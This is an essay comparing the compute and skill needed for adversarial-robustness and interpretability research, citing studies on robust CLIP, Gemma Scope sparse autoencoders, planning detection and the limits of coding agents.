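The adapted CLIP was still far from robust. On ImageNet it classified 51.9% of ordinary images and 19.6% of attacked ones correctly. A specialised classifier by Singh and colleagues had reached 56.3% under attack at the same budget. CLIP's advantage is that it also works on other kinds of images. Across 16 other datasets, the adapted model averaged 25.8% under attack, compared with 22.4% for an earlier method that uses no text. When Waseda and colleagues put their version into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, its score for captions of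 attacked images rose from 2.8 to 39.2, compared with 105.8 on ordinary images.

A newcomer could run this experiment on one rented GPU and still get the evaluation wrong. Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed in 16-bit precision were much weaker than those computed in 32-bit. People often use 16-bit precision to save memory, but here it would make a defence look stronger than it is.

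Some researchers could also train many ImageNet models without paying for the hardware. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), at universities in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, trained 36 robust networks for *Defense That Attacks*. A Google programme for researchers lent them TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. They used Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method with a perturbation budget of 2.

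One study tested whether adversarial examples made on one network would fool another. Examples made on robust networks reduced the accuracy of other robust networks to 13.2% on average, compared with 48.1% for examples made on ordinary networks. Training a network to resist attacks can therefore also make it more useful for attacking others. Richards and colleagues had lacked the compute to study a similar question fully on ImageNet.

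Awad and colleagues still had to limit their own study. They had 72 networks, counting a robust and an ordinary version of each design, and tested 128 of the 5,184 possible pairings. They also had to correct for the fact that some networks expected pixel values that a separate program had rescaled from 0–255 to between −1 and 1. For those networks, a change of 1 in the input equals a change of about 128 on the usual scale. Code that ignores this runs without an error message but tests the wrong perturbation budget.

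### What Gemma Scope took to build

A sparse autoencoder has to be trained for the particular model it will explain, and often for a particular place in that model. Google DeepMind did this on a large scale for Gemma 2, its family of freely downloadable language models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the calculation for each SAE:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

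$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

- *x* is the list of activations at one place in the language model, for one piece of text.
- *f* is a much longer list of features. The function σ sets a feature to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone.
- $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild *x* from the active features.
- The *W*s and *b*s are the parameters that training adjusts.
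- $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and λ sets how heavily training penalises each one.

Training a single SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activation vectors on eight TPU chips. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens takes about a day. A university group might manage one or two such runs, but Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs. These covered three places in every layer of two Gemma models, as well as parts of a third, with different numbers of features and levels of sparsity.

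The project used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 20% of its training compute is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is tens of times the compute used for Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and about 100 million times that used for the modular addition transformer.

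Storage was a problem too. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because this was much cheaper than rerunning the language models for every SAE. Training even one SAE required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built a system that let several training jobs share the data it read.

The second version, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as the first, and more than one trillion trained parameters. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation instead of rebuilding its activations, and versions adapted to Gemma's chat models. The team released it after making basic SAE research a lower priority, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the collection as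 a tool for other researchers.

### How released autoencoders lower the cost

Using a trained SAE takes little computation. The smallest ones for the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model have about 75 million parameters, so running one alongside the model adds about 3% to the computation. Google has already trained these SAEs, and anyone can download them. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to a Colab tutorial and a website where people can look up features without writing code, and it says that the ARENA course will switch to the new SAEs.

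Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, did a whole project with SAEs from the first release. Three of the five researchers were at universities and two were independent. They asked whether Gemma 2 chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. Their test has three steps:

1. They find a set of features that together account for most of the model's prediction of the next word.
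2. They keep the features that push the model towards a word it will write later.
3. They suppress those features early and let the model continue. If the next word changes, something in between changes, and the later word disappears, they count this as planning.

In one task, the model had to write a program that sorts pairs of values by the second value. The correct code includes a comma followed by an instruction containing the number 1, which selects the second value because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma and instruction, so the program failed.

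The study covered 60 programming tasks that the chat version of the model could solve. The chat version planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the method was inconclusive on the rest. The version without chat training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. This version sometimes planned towards the wrong word, so chat training seems to have improved an existing ability.

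The project also had to save compute. The model has 26 layers with 16,000 features each, so 100 pieces of text give about 42 million combinations to test. Rewriting 100 pieces of text for every combination would take an H100 about four days for a single prompt, even at its full rated single-precision speed. Nainani and colleagues first reduced the number of combinations to between 20,000 and 30,000, then tested related features in groups of about 50.

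### What users still cannot do

Nainani and colleagues say they studied the small Gemma model mainly because Google had released SAEs for all its layers. They had to use SAEs trained on the base model to study the chat version, which may have introduced errors. Gemma Scope 2 later provided SAEs trained on the chat versions of Gemma 3, but researchers who study other model families have to find a different collection or train new SAEs.

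Larger models remain hard to study even when the SAEs and transcoders for them are already trained. The parameters of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 take up about 54 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that tracing circuits in the larger models can take a lot of computation, and suggests using SAEs with 16,000 features instead of 262,000, although the larger SAEs give a richer analysis. The transcoders that follow a calculation across all layers exist only for the two smallest models.

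Users also can't change how Google trained the SAEs, which matters if the training had a flaw. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a problem of this kind. In many language models a few activations are enormous, so most of the variation among activations lies along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this one direction well gets an excellent score, even if it does badly on everything else:

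$$\frac{\text{share of the other variation missed}}{\text{share of all variation missed}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

Here *w* is the share of the variation that lies along the main direction. If *w* is 99% and the SAE rebuilds that part perfectly but misses a third of the rest, it misses only 0.33% of the total, so the score makes the error look 100 times smaller than it is. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, captured 99.96% of the variation but missed 33% of what lay outside the main direction.

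The features that seemed most important were the least reliable. When Delisle and Tan retrained the GPT-2 SAE from a different random start, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the new version. An SAE can split the main direction into features in many ways, and each run finds a different one.

The full solution, which requires training new SAEs, is to remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that reappear in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A simpler correction, which works on a downloaded SAE, is to leave features close to the main direction out of the ranking. Of the top 50 features that remained, 77.5–96% reappeared in another run, but the SAE reconstructed the activations no better than before.

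Delisle and Tan also checked SAEs that other groups had released. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs typically missed about twice as large a share of the variation outside the main direction as they did overall. In the first Gemma Scope, the two shares were almost the same. Two people at one university could therefore check a company's very large project, although they could not redo it.

The researchers needed little compute to train their own SAEs because they kept them small. They used five million activation vectors per model, compared with at least four billion in Gemma Scope. They usually trained ten SAEs for each of ten language models, which took an estimated 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 45 hours on one H100 at half its rated single-precision speed. This estimate excludes their many follow-up experiments.

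### The two fields compared

The table compares typical work at three levels. No row has a complete project budget, because researchers rarely count failed runs and early tests.

| Level | Robustness | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exercise | Adversarial training on MNIST: under 7 hours on a consumer graphics card | Patching the attention heads of GPT-2 Small: about 15 minutes on a laptop | Estimates from measured speeds |
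| Publishable project | Waseda and colleagues: 10 A100-hours for training, plus 72 to 480 for captions | Delisle and Tan: about 45 H100-hours for the main SAEs | **No reliable total** |
| Leading result | Bartoldson and colleagues: over 10²¹ FLOP | Lieberum and colleagues: about 6 × 10²² FLOP | Final training only for robustness; **no reliable compute figure for Gemma Scope 2** |

The publishable projects needed similar enough hardware that it alone would give little reason to choose one field over the other. Both started from models that others had trained. The leading results differ more in compute, but they also serve different purposes. The CIFAR-10 classifier set a record, and beating it by the same method would take even more compute. Gemma Scope is a set of tools, so the compute Google used to build it reduces the amount other researchers need.

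Researchers outside large companies often depended on somebody else's hardware. Awad and colleagues borrowed Google's TPUs. Delisle and Tan used Amazon cloud credits and ran their original experiments on H100s from the cloud provider Modal. Such arrangements can remove the compute barrier for one project, but researchers have to know about them and may have to apply again for the next. Published papers come from people who found the hardware they needed, so they can't show how common access was among academics and independent researchers.

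Access to compute also affects how well researchers can check their work. Delisle and Tan could train five copies of an SAE and see which features reappeared. Stalder and colleagues did not have enough compute to repeat their impressive result.

### What coding agents changed

Coding agents are AI systems that write programs, run them and fix the errors. They can do much of the work that once took a beginner months to learn, but the experiments they complete aren't always good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

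This pattern fits Nanda's ordering of research skills by speed of feedback. Agents seem to have lowered the skill barrier mainly for skills with the fastest feedback, such as writing and debugging experiments. But the study covered only two research questions, and it tested agents rather than beginners using them. A beginner with a good mentor might achieve much more with an agent than the agent did alone.

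In robustness research, the most serious mistakes often produce no error message for an agent to fix. Code will still run if it attacks a network in 16-bit numbers, uses the wrong pixel scale, or fails to average over a defence's random noise, but each mistake gives a believable number that makes the defence look too strong. An agent may give a newcomer the AutoAttack score they asked for, but the newcomer still needs to know that this score is not enough to evaluate a defence that uses randomness.

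Interpretability researchers also use language models to interpret features, which Olah and colleagues had done by hand. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe what each feature responds to and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. They did this for the 100 most important features and 100 chosen at random from each SAE they tested.

Automating the descriptions did not make up for choosing the wrong features. For the features ranked most important in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, descriptions written by language models scored 0.55 in one test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score rose to 0.73 after Delisle and Tan trained a new SAE without the main direction. The language models could describe features quickly, but the researchers had to notice that the original ranking was misleading.

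People also had to decide what counted as evidence. Nainani and colleagues automated most of their search for planning but spent a significant part of their effort on ambiguous cases. Sometimes the word the model seemed to be planning was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been copying it. Other times, suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense, which could mean that the researchers had removed a plan or had broken the model. An agent can run such a test thousands of times, but repeating it doesn't show which explanation is right.
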